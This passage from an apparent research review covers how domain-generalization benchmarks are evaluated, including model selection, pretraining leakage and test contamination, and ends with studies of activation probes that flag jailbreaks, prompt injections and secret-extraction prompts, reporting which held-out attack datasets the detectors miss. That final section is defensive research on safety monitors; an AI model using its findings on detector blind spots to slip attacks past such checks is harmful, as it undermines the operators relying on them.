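The comparison also can't reliably distinguish algorithms with similar scores. ERM's average fell from 67.0 in the first version to 66.6 in the second, published in 2021, a larger change than the 0.2-point gap between ERM and CORAL in the first. MMD's average fell from 66.8 to 63.3, mostly because its DomainNet score dropped from 39.4 to 23.4, with a standard error of 9.5. CORAL had the highest average in the 2021 version, 67.5, but no algorithm's improvement over ERM was statistically significant. That version's advice is to use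 ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL.

### How the selection rule changes the score

ERM averaged 1.9 points higher with oracle selection than with validation on the training domains, and 3.2 points lower with LODO cross-validation. Its score under LODO cross-validation was lower than under training-domain validation on six of the seven benchmarks and the same on Rotated MNIST.

Most of the 3.2-point fall comes from Colored MNIST, where ERM dropped from 52.0 to 34.2, lowering the seven-benchmark average by 2.5 points. Without Colored MNIST, ERM averages 69.5 and 68.7 under the two rules.

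In Colored MNIST, a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour matches the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the third. A network trained on one of these domains does best by relying on colour. On the 10% domain, it learns to predict the opposite of the label that matches the colour.

LODO cross-validation puts the network in this position because it holds out one of the three domains for testing and another for validation, leaving only one for training. The table shows the validation score that these percentages imply for a network relying on colour, and the test accuracy that ERM achieved.

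| Test domain (how often colour matches the label) | Domains left for training and validation | Validation score of a network that relies on colour (%) | ERM, validation on the training domains (%) | ERM, LODO cross-validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 15 | 72.7 | 46.0 |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 10 | 73.2 | 46.6 |
| 10% | 90% and 80% | 85 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In the first row, a network trained on the 80% domain scores 10% on the 10% domain, and a network trained on the 10% domain scores 20% on the 80% domain, so the average is 15%. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both. LODO cross-validation therefore favours settings under which the network barely learns, and the final model does little better than guessing. This closely fits the 2021 results, in which ERM averaged 36.7%, the same as guessing on two folds and relying on colour on the third would give ((50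 + 50 + 10) / 3).

Validation on the training domains avoids the problem in the first two rows because the network trains on both remaining domains together. Colour then matches the label about half the time, which makes it useless for prediction, so the network learns shape. Holding out a domain for validation removes the contrast between domains that would show colour to be unreliable. The risk is greatest when there are few domains and one is unlike the rest.

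Neither rule helps in the third row, because colour predicts the label well in both training domains and any validation on them favours models that use it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested adding a fourth domain to the benchmark. The worst fold came much closer to the typical one when colour was again mostly reversed in the added domain, but not when colour mostly matched the label there. The low score in the third row is therefore partly due to the designers' choice of domains.

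Oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy in the third row from 10.0% to 30.0% and IRM's from 10.1% to 65.2%. IRM can produce a network that mostly ignores colour, but a researcher without data from the test domain had no way to tell which settings produced it. This is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm as incomplete if its designers don't say how to choose its settings.

The choice of model-selection rule can also change the ranking. In the 2021 version, with LODO cross-validation, CORAL averaged 65.0 and ERM 63.2. This 1.8-point lead contradicts the paper's statement that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. Most of the lead comes from Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, where the scores are noisy.

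### Testing on two domains at once

*NICO++*, by Zhang, He and colleagues, called leave-one-domain-out (LODO) evaluation a compromise that researchers accept because most benchmarks have so few domains. A deployed model has to handle many kinds of new data, but each LODO model is tested on only one, so the spread between folds doesn't measure how much a single model's performance varies across different kinds of data.

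In 2023, Zhang and colleagues published a larger benchmark, NICO++, as an alternative. It has about 232,400 photographs in 80 categories. Its ten common domains are settings and conditions such as grass, water, autumn and dim light, and every category appears in all of them. Each category also has ten domains of its own. Six of the common domains were public when the paper came out. Zhang and colleagues trained on four of these and tested on the other two. They did this three times, so that each of the six was a test domain once.

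ERM averaged 77.4% on the held-out domains, MLDG 78.0%, CORAL 78.6%, and the best method, EoA, 79.2%. EoA averages a model's weights over the course of training and then combines several such models. Five of the 19 algorithms compared with ERM scored below it. A reference model trained on other images from the test domains reached 89.3%, so EoA closed less than a sixth of the gap between ERM and this model.

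These results agree with DomainBed's, though the best rivals lead ERM by somewhat more. They also vary less between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained ERM with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 on PACS. A one-point difference between algorithms on NICO++ is therefore less likely to be due to chance in training, but six domains still give little evidence of how the algorithms would rank on new ones.

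In a harder version of the test, the mix of domains differed from category to category. In one variant, a background that appeared with one category in training could appear with another in the test, making it a potentially misleading shortcut. StableNet, which reweights the training examples to break links between features, beat ERM by 3.2 points in this variant (77.4% to 74.2%), but by only 0.2 points in a variant without misleading backgrounds. Some of the larger lead may be luck, because StableNet was the best of ten rivals in the first variant. Still, the contrast suggests that a specialised algorithm needs a harmful shortcut in the data to show an advantage.

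Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the domains of each benchmark agree on labels. They trained one model on the source domains and another on the target domain, then counted how often the two disagreed. This measure is doubtful for PACS, where it indicates strong disagreement about labels. A horse has the same label in a sketch as in a photograph, so much of that disagreement probably comes from models that fail on unfamiliar styles.

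### Whether the benchmarks can reveal a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM may look strong because most benchmarks do not penalise shortcuts. Their argument starts from a pattern known as accuracy on the line, in which accuracy on the held-out domain often rises roughly linearly with accuracy on the training domains across many models. ERM is designed to improve accuracy on the training domains, and on such a benchmark this also improves accuracy on the held-out domain.

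A model that relies on a shortcut can still be the more accurate one in a new domain where the shortcut has weakened, as an example with coloured digits shows. One model uses only shape and is right 75% of the time in every domain. Another uses only colour and is right 85% of the time in the training domains. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in the held-out domain, the colour model is still ahead, by 80% to 75%. The shape model is more accurate only when the match falls below 75%, and at 10% it is ahead by 75% to 10%. Salaudeen et al. stated the general condition in an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. For a shortcut to do harm, the misleading relationship has to reverse in the new domain or become sufficiently weak.

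When that condition holds, models that lean on the shortcut do better on the training domains and worse on the held-out one, so the rising line disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with a strong rising line cannot show whether an algorithm removes shortcuts, and they call such a benchmark misspecified. They audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks built on shifts in real data, and most of the leading datasets showed the line. The ICLR 2026 version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists the few that pass and suggests building new ones around outside events that change the data, such as a pandemic.

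Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this work, gives a medical example. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after making the diagnosis. The model relied on the tube, so it could miss patients who had not yet been treated. Testing on a held-out hospital would not expose the problem if its X-rays also showed tubes in treated patients.

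According to the same account, averaging results over datasets is risky. In DomainBed, for example, when both methods used oracle selection, IRM beat ERM by 35 points on the Colored MNIST domain where colour is misleading, but by only 0.3 points on average over seven benchmarks.

Many researchers accept a more reassuring interpretation of accuracy on the line, that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. If so, ERM is a sensible default, and a benchmark where accuracy on new domains rises with accuracy on the training domains is a fair sample of the shifts that models meet. The LODO score can then be a good estimate of performance on a new source that resembles the held-out ones, even if the benchmark cannot test whether a method removes shortcuts. A benchmark cannot settle this disagreement because it is about which shifts a model will face after deployment.

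Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, answer that averaging can produce the line. Suppose the colour cue is still right 85% of the time for nine tenths of the held-out examples but only 10% of the time for the remaining tenth. The colour model then scores 77.5% overall, above the shape model's 75%, despite failing badly on the last tenth. Their search method, OODSelect, looks for groups of held-out examples on which the line does not hold, and it found such groups in widely used benchmarks.

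A search through many examples will find some group like this by chance. The groups they found were coherent in meaning, which is stronger evidence because a random collection of failures would not be.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests another reason why specialised methods help little on DomainBed. Methods that remove shortcuts do well when the shortcut is simple and changes sharply between domains, as colour does in Colored MNIST. In benchmarks like DomainBed's other datasets, shortcuts may be present but too subtle and complex for an algorithm to isolate. If so, better benchmarks alone would not make the algorithms work.

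The paper's own experiment, on a version of Colored MNIST with less label noise, also shows that the amount of data matters. With 500 training examples, ERM reached 69.0% accuracy on the new domain, IRM 72.0% and a method aimed specifically at colour 74.5%, while a reference model without access to colour reached 82.0%. With 2,000 examples, ERM reached 90.0%, IRM 91.0%, the colour-specific method 91.5% and the reference model 93.0%. The gap between ERM and the colour-specific method shrank from 5.5 points to 1.5.

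### How far algorithms differ from ERM in 2025 and 2026

Recent gains are larger on benchmarks built around a known shortcut. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) tested a method that breaks the link between colour and label in Colored MNIST. The method raised accuracy by more than 20% on the domain where colour is misleading, with LODO cross-validation as the selection rule. It had no advantage when the training data contained no strong shortcut.

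On the more natural benchmarks, changing the network has mattered about as much as changing the algorithm. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022), Li, Shen and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, using plain ERM. On DomainNet, Office-Home and VLCS it beat a ResNet-50 trained with the best specialised algorithms, though the two networks have similar numbers of parameters. The paper attributes this to transformers tending to rely on shape, while convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 tend to rely on texture. A drawing of an elephant keeps the trunk and large ears but loses the grey skin, so a network that relies on shape is more likely to recognise it.

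The paper's own model, GMoE, adds groups of small sub-networks called experts to the transformer and sends each part of an image to a few of them.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (June 2026) compares methods separately for each type of network. The table gives averages over PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, with validation on the training domains. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

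| Network | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Lead over ERM on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ERM | 59.8 | – |
| ResNet-50 | CORAL | 58.1 | −1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Fishr | 60.8 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | SAGM | 61.9 | 2.1 |
| DeiT-S | ERM | 61.9 | – |
| DeiT-S | GMoE | 64.2 | 2.3 |
| DeiT-S | MESSI | 66.2 | 4.3 |

Fishr constrains the gradients during training, while SAGM favours solutions whose performance changes little when the weights change slightly. SAGM improved on ERM by as much as switching to a transformer improved ERM. However, the switch lowered ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita from 47.2% to 42.0%.

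MESSI's lead of 4.3 points is much larger than any in the original DomainBed study, but not all of it comes from the training algorithm. On PACS, ERM scored 86.2% with the plain transformer and 89.1% with experts added, while MESSI scored 90.9% with the same experts. About three fifths of the gain on PACS therefore came from the architecture. Matching features across all the domains lowered the score of the network with experts to 87.1%, so the choice of which domains to match mattered. MESSI also took 12.4 times as long to train as ERM on a ResNet-50. A faster variant took 4.2 times as long and averaged 64.3%, close to GMoE.

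Baselines also remain inconsistent between papers. ERM on a ResNet-50 averages 59.8% on these four benchmarks in both the 2026 paper and the 2021 version of DomainBed. CORAL averages 58.1% in the 2026 paper but 61.0% in DomainBed, where it was the strongest algorithm. That 2.9-point difference for the same algorithm and network is larger than SAGM's lead over ERM.

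## Whether the held-out domain was really unseen

When a researcher in those comparisons held out the photographs in PACS, the ResNet-50 had already been trained on more than a million others in ImageNet, with labels that include dogs, elephants and guitars. Information about a held-out domain can also reach a model through tuning, when researchers adjust the settings or the method itself to improve results on that domain. Oracle selection does this openly, but it can also happen unintentionally, when a team chooses the range of settings to search after years of seeing results on the same benchmarks.

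*NS-Copilot* (2026), a paper on a system that analyses brain recordings with nine pretrained models, describes a case of leakage through tuning. The developers of BrainOmni, one of the nine, had excluded a dataset from pretraining but used part of it to test their model. They knew those results when they made design choices, so the paper does not call BrainOmni fully naive to that dataset.

### Training only the last layer

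Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much of a LODO score comes from ImageNet. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with labels and trained it with ERM, updating either the whole network or only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a label. Updating only the last layer relies more on pretraining and less on the benchmark's training domains. With enough training data, updating the whole network should work better.

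They also measured how much each domain resembles ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, a researcher passes two sets of images through an image-recognition network called Inception and records the features it produces. The researcher then summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means were 3 and 1 and the standard deviations 2 and 1, the FID would be 4 + 1 = 5. A lower FID means more similar images.

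| Held-out domain | FID from ImageNet | Last layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoon | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketch | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

On the three domains most like ImageNet, training only the last layer gave better results than training the whole network, but on sketches it was 31 points worse. Averaged over Office-Home, it scored 67.9% against 65.5% for the whole network, a lead about as large as CORAL's over ERM on the same benchmark. A method could therefore rank higher just by preserving pretrained features, without learning anything more from the training domains.

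The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. On DomainNet, training only the last layer gave higher accuracy on photographs (61.9% against 59.0%) but much lower accuracy on quick drawings (3.4% against 12.6%). Yu and colleagues also froze the first one, two or three of the network's four main blocks. On four held-out domains, all photographs or art, accuracy rose as they froze more blocks.

This evidence for leakage is indirect. Training a whole network can damage good pretrained features, so the last-layer method might do better even on a domain that pretraining never covered. The link with FID makes leakage the more likely explanation, but that link is based on seven domains from two benchmarks.

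### Pretraining without labels

Yu and colleagues next tried networks pretrained by self-supervision, which uses images without their labels. One of these, MoCo-v2, is trained to recognise that two altered copies of a picture come from the same picture. With MoCo-v2, the last-layer method lost its advantage, averaging 43.4% on Office-Home against 57.3% for the whole network. The same happened with the other four self-supervised networks they tried. The advantage remained when they changed the size or type of network but still pretrained it with labels.

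They conclude that self-supervised pretraining leaks less because the network never learns which label goes with which image. But it is still trained on the ImageNet images, so it may learn what photographs look like. The last-layer method may also have lost its advantage because self-supervised features are harder for a single layer to use. With SimCLR, another self-supervised method, it scored only 11.8%. Whole-network accuracy also fell, from 65.5% with labelled pretraining to 57.3% with MoCo-v2.

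Training from scratch would rule out pretraining leakage, but only two of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues used, DomainNet and NICO++, have enough images for it.

### Testing one model on three domains

To study leakage through tuning, Yu and colleagues divided the six domains of DomainNet into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. They did the same with NICO++. They then measured how much higher accuracy was with oracle selection than with validation on the training domains.

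Oracle selection can pick whichever settings suit a single test domain, but with three test domains it has to pick one combination of settings for all of them, which is harder to fit to any one domain.

| Test domains | Gain from oracle selection, one domain at a time (points) | Gain, three domains at once (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.53 | 35% |
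| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.04 | 38% |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 | 42% |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.10 | 79% |

The percentages look large because the original gains were small, and some gain remained in every row. A one-point gain still matters in a field where many algorithms differ by less. The remedy also requires benchmarks with many domains, since holding out three of the four domains in PACS would leave only one for training.

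Yu and colleagues then ranked ten algorithms again, using self-supervised pretraining and, on DomainNet and NICO++, two test domains per model. With MoCo-v2 pretraining, Fishr fell from third to eighth, RSC rose from seventh to second, and ERM stayed sixth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over a stretch of training, came first in the old ranking and in every new one.

The ranking of algorithms trained without pretraining serves as a reference for judging which kind of pretraining gives the more trustworthy ranking. Its rank correlation was 0.26 with the ranking from labelled pretraining and 0.58 with the ranking from self-supervised pretraining with MoCo-v2. That favours self-supervision, but unrelated rankings of ten algorithms would often correlate by 0.3 or more by chance. The changes in rank also look larger than they are, because the average scores of the bottom six algorithms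 in the MoCo-v2 ranking lie within one point of each other.

### Retraining CLIP without drawings

CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, far more than ImageNet contains. It does far better on sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet. It might have applied what it learned about objects from photographs to drawings, or its training data might have included many drawings.

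Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations by retraining CLIP from scratch. They started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, after removing near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images (mostly photographs), renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on those labels to sort the rest. They set the threshold so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural were natural. This gave them 57 million natural images.

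The control was a random sample of 57 million pictures from the same collection, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues made a third training set by replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because some tests of renditions contained photographs and some tests of photographs contained renditions.

| Training set (57 million pictures each) | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
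|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on renditions fell by 21.8 points, more than half, while its accuracy on natural images did not fall. The random sample also contained many ambiguous pictures, but these are unlikely to explain the difference, because adding only clear renditions, as in the third training set, restored the accuracy.

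The models in this experiment are small by current standards, but accuracy fell by about the same proportion for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger ones. Some knowledge did carry over from photographs to renditions. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

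### Why removing duplicates is not enough

An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and others removed the training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and CLIP still did well. The new classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, around 11 million, were renditions. The study had left most of the test domain in the training data.

In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched LAION for copies of benchmark images by comparing CLIP embeddings. They found identical or near-identical copies of 4.6% of ImageNet's test images and 10.7% of those in OpenImages, another large collection of photographs. A version of CLIP trained on LAION scored 67.7% on the ImageNet images with near-identical copies and 53.5% on those without.

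Because there were few copied pictures, they raised the overall score by only 0.6 points, from 53.5% to 54.2%. The search was deliberately strict and missed most cropped, rotated or recoloured copies, so the true effect may be larger. It is still small compared with the 21.8-point loss in the retraining experiment.

Copies can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation pictures with identical copies in the training set, nearly all under a different label. A ResNet-50 got only 30% of these right, compared with 80% for the whole validation set, apparently because it had memorised the training label.

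### DomainBed split by what pretraining taught

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in DomainBed by searching LAION for the picture most similar to each test picture. A close match only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning.

How well the pretrained model already matched a picture with its label was a much better predictor. For a picture of a dog, the measure is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and of a phrase like "a photo of a dog". Teterwak and colleagues computed this before any fine-tuning and split five DomainBed datasets at a similarity of 0.21. They discarded pictures below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as text.

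Each method was trained on the full datasets with one domain held out at a time, and the two parts of the held-out domain were scored separately. CLIPood, the best single method, fine-tunes CLIP while keeping its weights and outputs close to the original. The reference model was trained on examples from every domain, including the test domain.

| Method | Pictures CLIP already matched well (%) | Pictures it matched poorly (%) |
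|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Reference model | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalise. On the well-matched pictures, ERM did worse than CLIP that had not been fine-tuned, so training on the source domains destroyed useful knowledge.

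The 27.6-point gap between CLIPood's two scores overstates the effect of pretraining, because poorly matched pictures are also harder. In many of them, the labelled object is small or something else dominates the scene, and even the reference model lost 15.2 points on them. Difficulty explains much less on Terra Incognita, the wildlife-camera benchmark, where the reference model scored 83.2% on the poorly matched pictures but no method that had to generalise from other cameras exceeded 25%.

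The split is also based on CLIP's own behaviour rather than on the contents of its training data. CLIP can match a picture poorly to its label even when LAION contained thousands like it.

Retraining CLIP for every domain would take a great deal of computation, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget the target domain. They trained it until a classifier could not tell its features for DomainNet pictures from its features for random noise, while also training it on 595,000 ordinary captioned pictures. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on its quick drawings from 12.1% to 0.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the procedure affected more than the target domain.

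They then fine-tuned this altered model on ImageNet. MIRO, a method that keeps features close to the pretrained ones, reached 74.1% on ImageNet, against 69.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, MIRO scored 33.2%, against 52.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Staying close to pretrained features may work poorly when those features do not cover the new domain.

### The case for leaving pretraining in

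People who deploy image classifiers usually start from a pretrained network. Yu and colleagues themselves say that anyone who wants the best accuracy on new data should use the strongest pretrained weights available. Teterwak and colleagues tested with CLIP because they consider it more realistic. A shop sorting drawings of its products benefits from the millions of drawings CLIP has seen, and a test that excluded those drawings from pretraining would underestimate the shop's accuracy.

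The whole pipeline's score is the right one for this user if pretraining covers the user's data about as well as it covered the held-out domain. Drawings are common on the web, so the shop can probably assume this. A factory that inspects parts with its own X-ray machine probably can't, and a high score on held-out sketches would be weak evidence of how well the model would work on its X-rays.

The disagreement is largely about which quantity to measure, and different tests estimate different ones:

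| Test | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Hold a domain out of fine-tuning and use the strongest pretraining | Accuracy of the finished system on a new domain that pretraining covers equally well |
| Fine-tune the same pretrained network with several algorithms | Which algorithm makes the best use of that network |
| Use the pretrained model as it is, or train only its last layer | How much of the accuracy was available before full fine-tuning |
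| Train from scratch, or pretrain without the held-out domain | How well the learner generalises to a domain absent from all of its data |

Papers on new algorithms usually report results from the first two tests as if they came from the last. The CLIP experiment shows how much results from the first and last tests can differ.

### What "held out" can mean for a language model

The problem is worse for language models, because their pretraining data cover much of the public web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that commercial developers often do not specify their data sources. When a researcher fine-tunes such a model on eight public datasets and tests it on a ninth, the ninth is held out only from the fine-tuning and may have been in the pretraining data, answers included.

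Testing the model before fine-tuning as well gives a baseline, as in Edman and colleagues' experiment on abusive language. Any knowledge of the ninth dataset from pretraining was present both before and after, so the change in score comes from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning may work partly by helping the model use what it had already read, so even the change does not cleanly measure generalisation from the eight datasets.

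If the pretraining data are public, a researcher can search them for the test set. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for 24 benchmarks. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and flagged the item if at least 80% of its strings appeared in the text. In DCLM-baseline, a large public collection for training language models, they flagged 27.7% of a sample from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and 40.1% of a sample from SQuAD, a reading test. For SQuAD they searched for the passages, which come from Wikipedia, so a match does not mean the questions had leaked. But across the 24 benchmarks, 82.6% of the flagged items in that collection appeared with the question and the correct answer.

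Searching the training data can reveal unexpected leakage. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) used documents that its authors regarded as unpublished, but a search of the language model OLMo-2's public training data flagged 21% of them as seen. The model's continuations of those documents were closer to the real text than its continuations of the others, which suggests that it had memorised some of them.

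The size of the effect varies. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), a study of models that interpret microscope slides of tissue, found that one model scored 3 to 8 points higher on slides that overlapped with its training data than on clean ones. The audit matched slides by their identifiers, so it would miss any slide whose identifier had changed. It also could not measure leakage from the image encoders' pretraining, because the encoders' developers generally don't disclose their data.

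Exact text search has a similar limit because it misses paraphrases and translations. It also can't detect a familiar kind of task in new words, the language equivalent of the 11 million renditions that remained after duplicates were removed.

When the training data are secret, researchers can only test the model's behaviour. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to guess it. The content of a question rarely determines its wrong options, so a model that reproduces one has probably seen the question. Models succeeded much more often on older benchmarks than on the paper's newly generated questions. In some of the new questions, the options followed a pattern, so a model could guess the hidden one without any leakage. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tests how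 reliable such checks are on 11 models whose pretraining data are public.

### New test sets and release dates

A more direct solution is to use test data that did not exist when the developers trained the model. *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for judging videos of robots, includes clips generated after the release of every model it evaluates, so no model can have trained on those clips. But the instructions and opening scenes come from public datasets, so a model might recognise them.

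A new test set is no longer clean once someone copies it to the web. Xu and colleagues searched for items from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and flagged none in the two older collections they checked. In two web crawls from early 2025, they flagged 0.9% of the items in the first and 2.0% in the second. Some benchmark makers therefore keep a private test set or replace the questions regularly.

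Data collected after a model's release can still come from a domain it was pretrained on. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, show this with models that forecast time series such as temperatures and exchange rates. They tested six pretrained models only on observations from 2026, after all six had been released, and compared them with seven other methods. The pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series. Their largest lead, a 28% lower error than the best classical method, was on weekly page views of Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia page views up to late 2023 made up most of the pretraining data for TimesFM, one of the model families.

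To check whether page views simply suit all pretrained models, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM with Chronos, another pretrained family, on the same series, so that any difference in difficulty cancelled out. When they ranked the six models on each series, TimesFM models placed 0.53 ranks better than Chronos models on Wikipedia data and 0.09 ranks better on everything else. The effect is modest and comes from one model family and one matching domain, but it fits the CLIP result. In both cases, a precaution against training on the test examples left the model familiar with that kind of data.

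Neither a search for test items nor a release date can establish that a domain is new to a model. Someone who needs that guarantee has to use a model with public training data and search that data for the kind of material in the test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask developers to disclose enough about their training data to make such searches possible for more models.

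## Detectors of harmful prompts tested on unseen datasets

Companies that run language models often use a detector to flag prompts that ask for harmful help or try to take control of the model. Attackers keep inventing new kinds of prompt, so the detector has to recognise prompts unlike those in its training data. Published detectors often reach an AUC above 0.99, but usually on a within-distribution split. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 held out whole datasets or kinds of attack instead, and most found much lower scores.

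### How a probe classifies a prompt

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. Training a probe does not change the language model, and running it takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

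Fomin trained probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts fall into four broad types. Harmful requests ask directly for dangerous help. Jailbreaks use role play or similar framing to get around a model's safety training. Prompt injections are meant to replace the model's instructions, often from inside an email or document it is processing for someone else. Extraction attempts are meant to make the model reveal a secret, such as a password. The benign prompts include office emails, general questions and everyday instructions.

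For Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, the probe takes the 4,096 activations of the last layer at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores above 0.5 counts as malicious. Fomin merged the smallest dataset, with 114 prompts, into a similar one, which left 17 folds.

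### How much the score falls

| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, so one of the figures in that row must be slightly off.)

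With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranks a benign prompt above a malicious one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs under ordinary cross-validation, but in 88 of every 1,000 on held-out datasets (an AUC of 0.912). A partial run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave an AUC of 0.910 on held-out datasets, so a much larger model did not help.

The true gap may be wider. For the models other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose the layer with the best LODO accuracy, which is a mild form of oracle selection. A search for duplicates also found that 10.5% of prompts were exact copies shared between datasets, all of them benign, so a probe can train on some of the prompts in a benign test fold.

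Six datasets come with their own official test sets, which allows a comparison for each one:

| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the dataset (%) | Accuracy when training excluded it (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (injections and benign prompts) | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and benign prompts) | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
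| Enron (office emails) | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections and benign prompts) | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections and benign prompts) | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for a dataset come from different samples of its prompts. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so chance alone could produce a gap of 2.5 points on that dataset.

The type of attack does not predict well what share of prompts a probe will catch. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in one and 42.8% in the other. The choice of language model can matter even more. On InjecAgent, which contains injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. The Qwen probe's AUC of 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation did not reveal this failure.

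A probe can still be useful at these levels. Fomin compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, after setting the probe's threshold so that both wrongly flagged 3% of benign prompts. The probe caught more indirect injections than LlamaGuard (60.4% vs 27.4%) but fewer harmful requests (63.9% vs 97.4%). Fomin could exclude the test datasets from the probe's training but not from LlamaGuard's, so the comparison may favour LlamaGuard.

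### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin's explanation is that a dataset's format can reveal the label when all its examples have the same label. Six of the 11 one-class datasets are entirely malicious and the other five are entirely benign. A probe can learn that email headers mean "benign" because the Enron emails have them, without learning anything about attacks.

To check that the datasets are easy to tell apart, Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, here 131,072, of which only about 47 are active at once. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable idea, such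 as role play.

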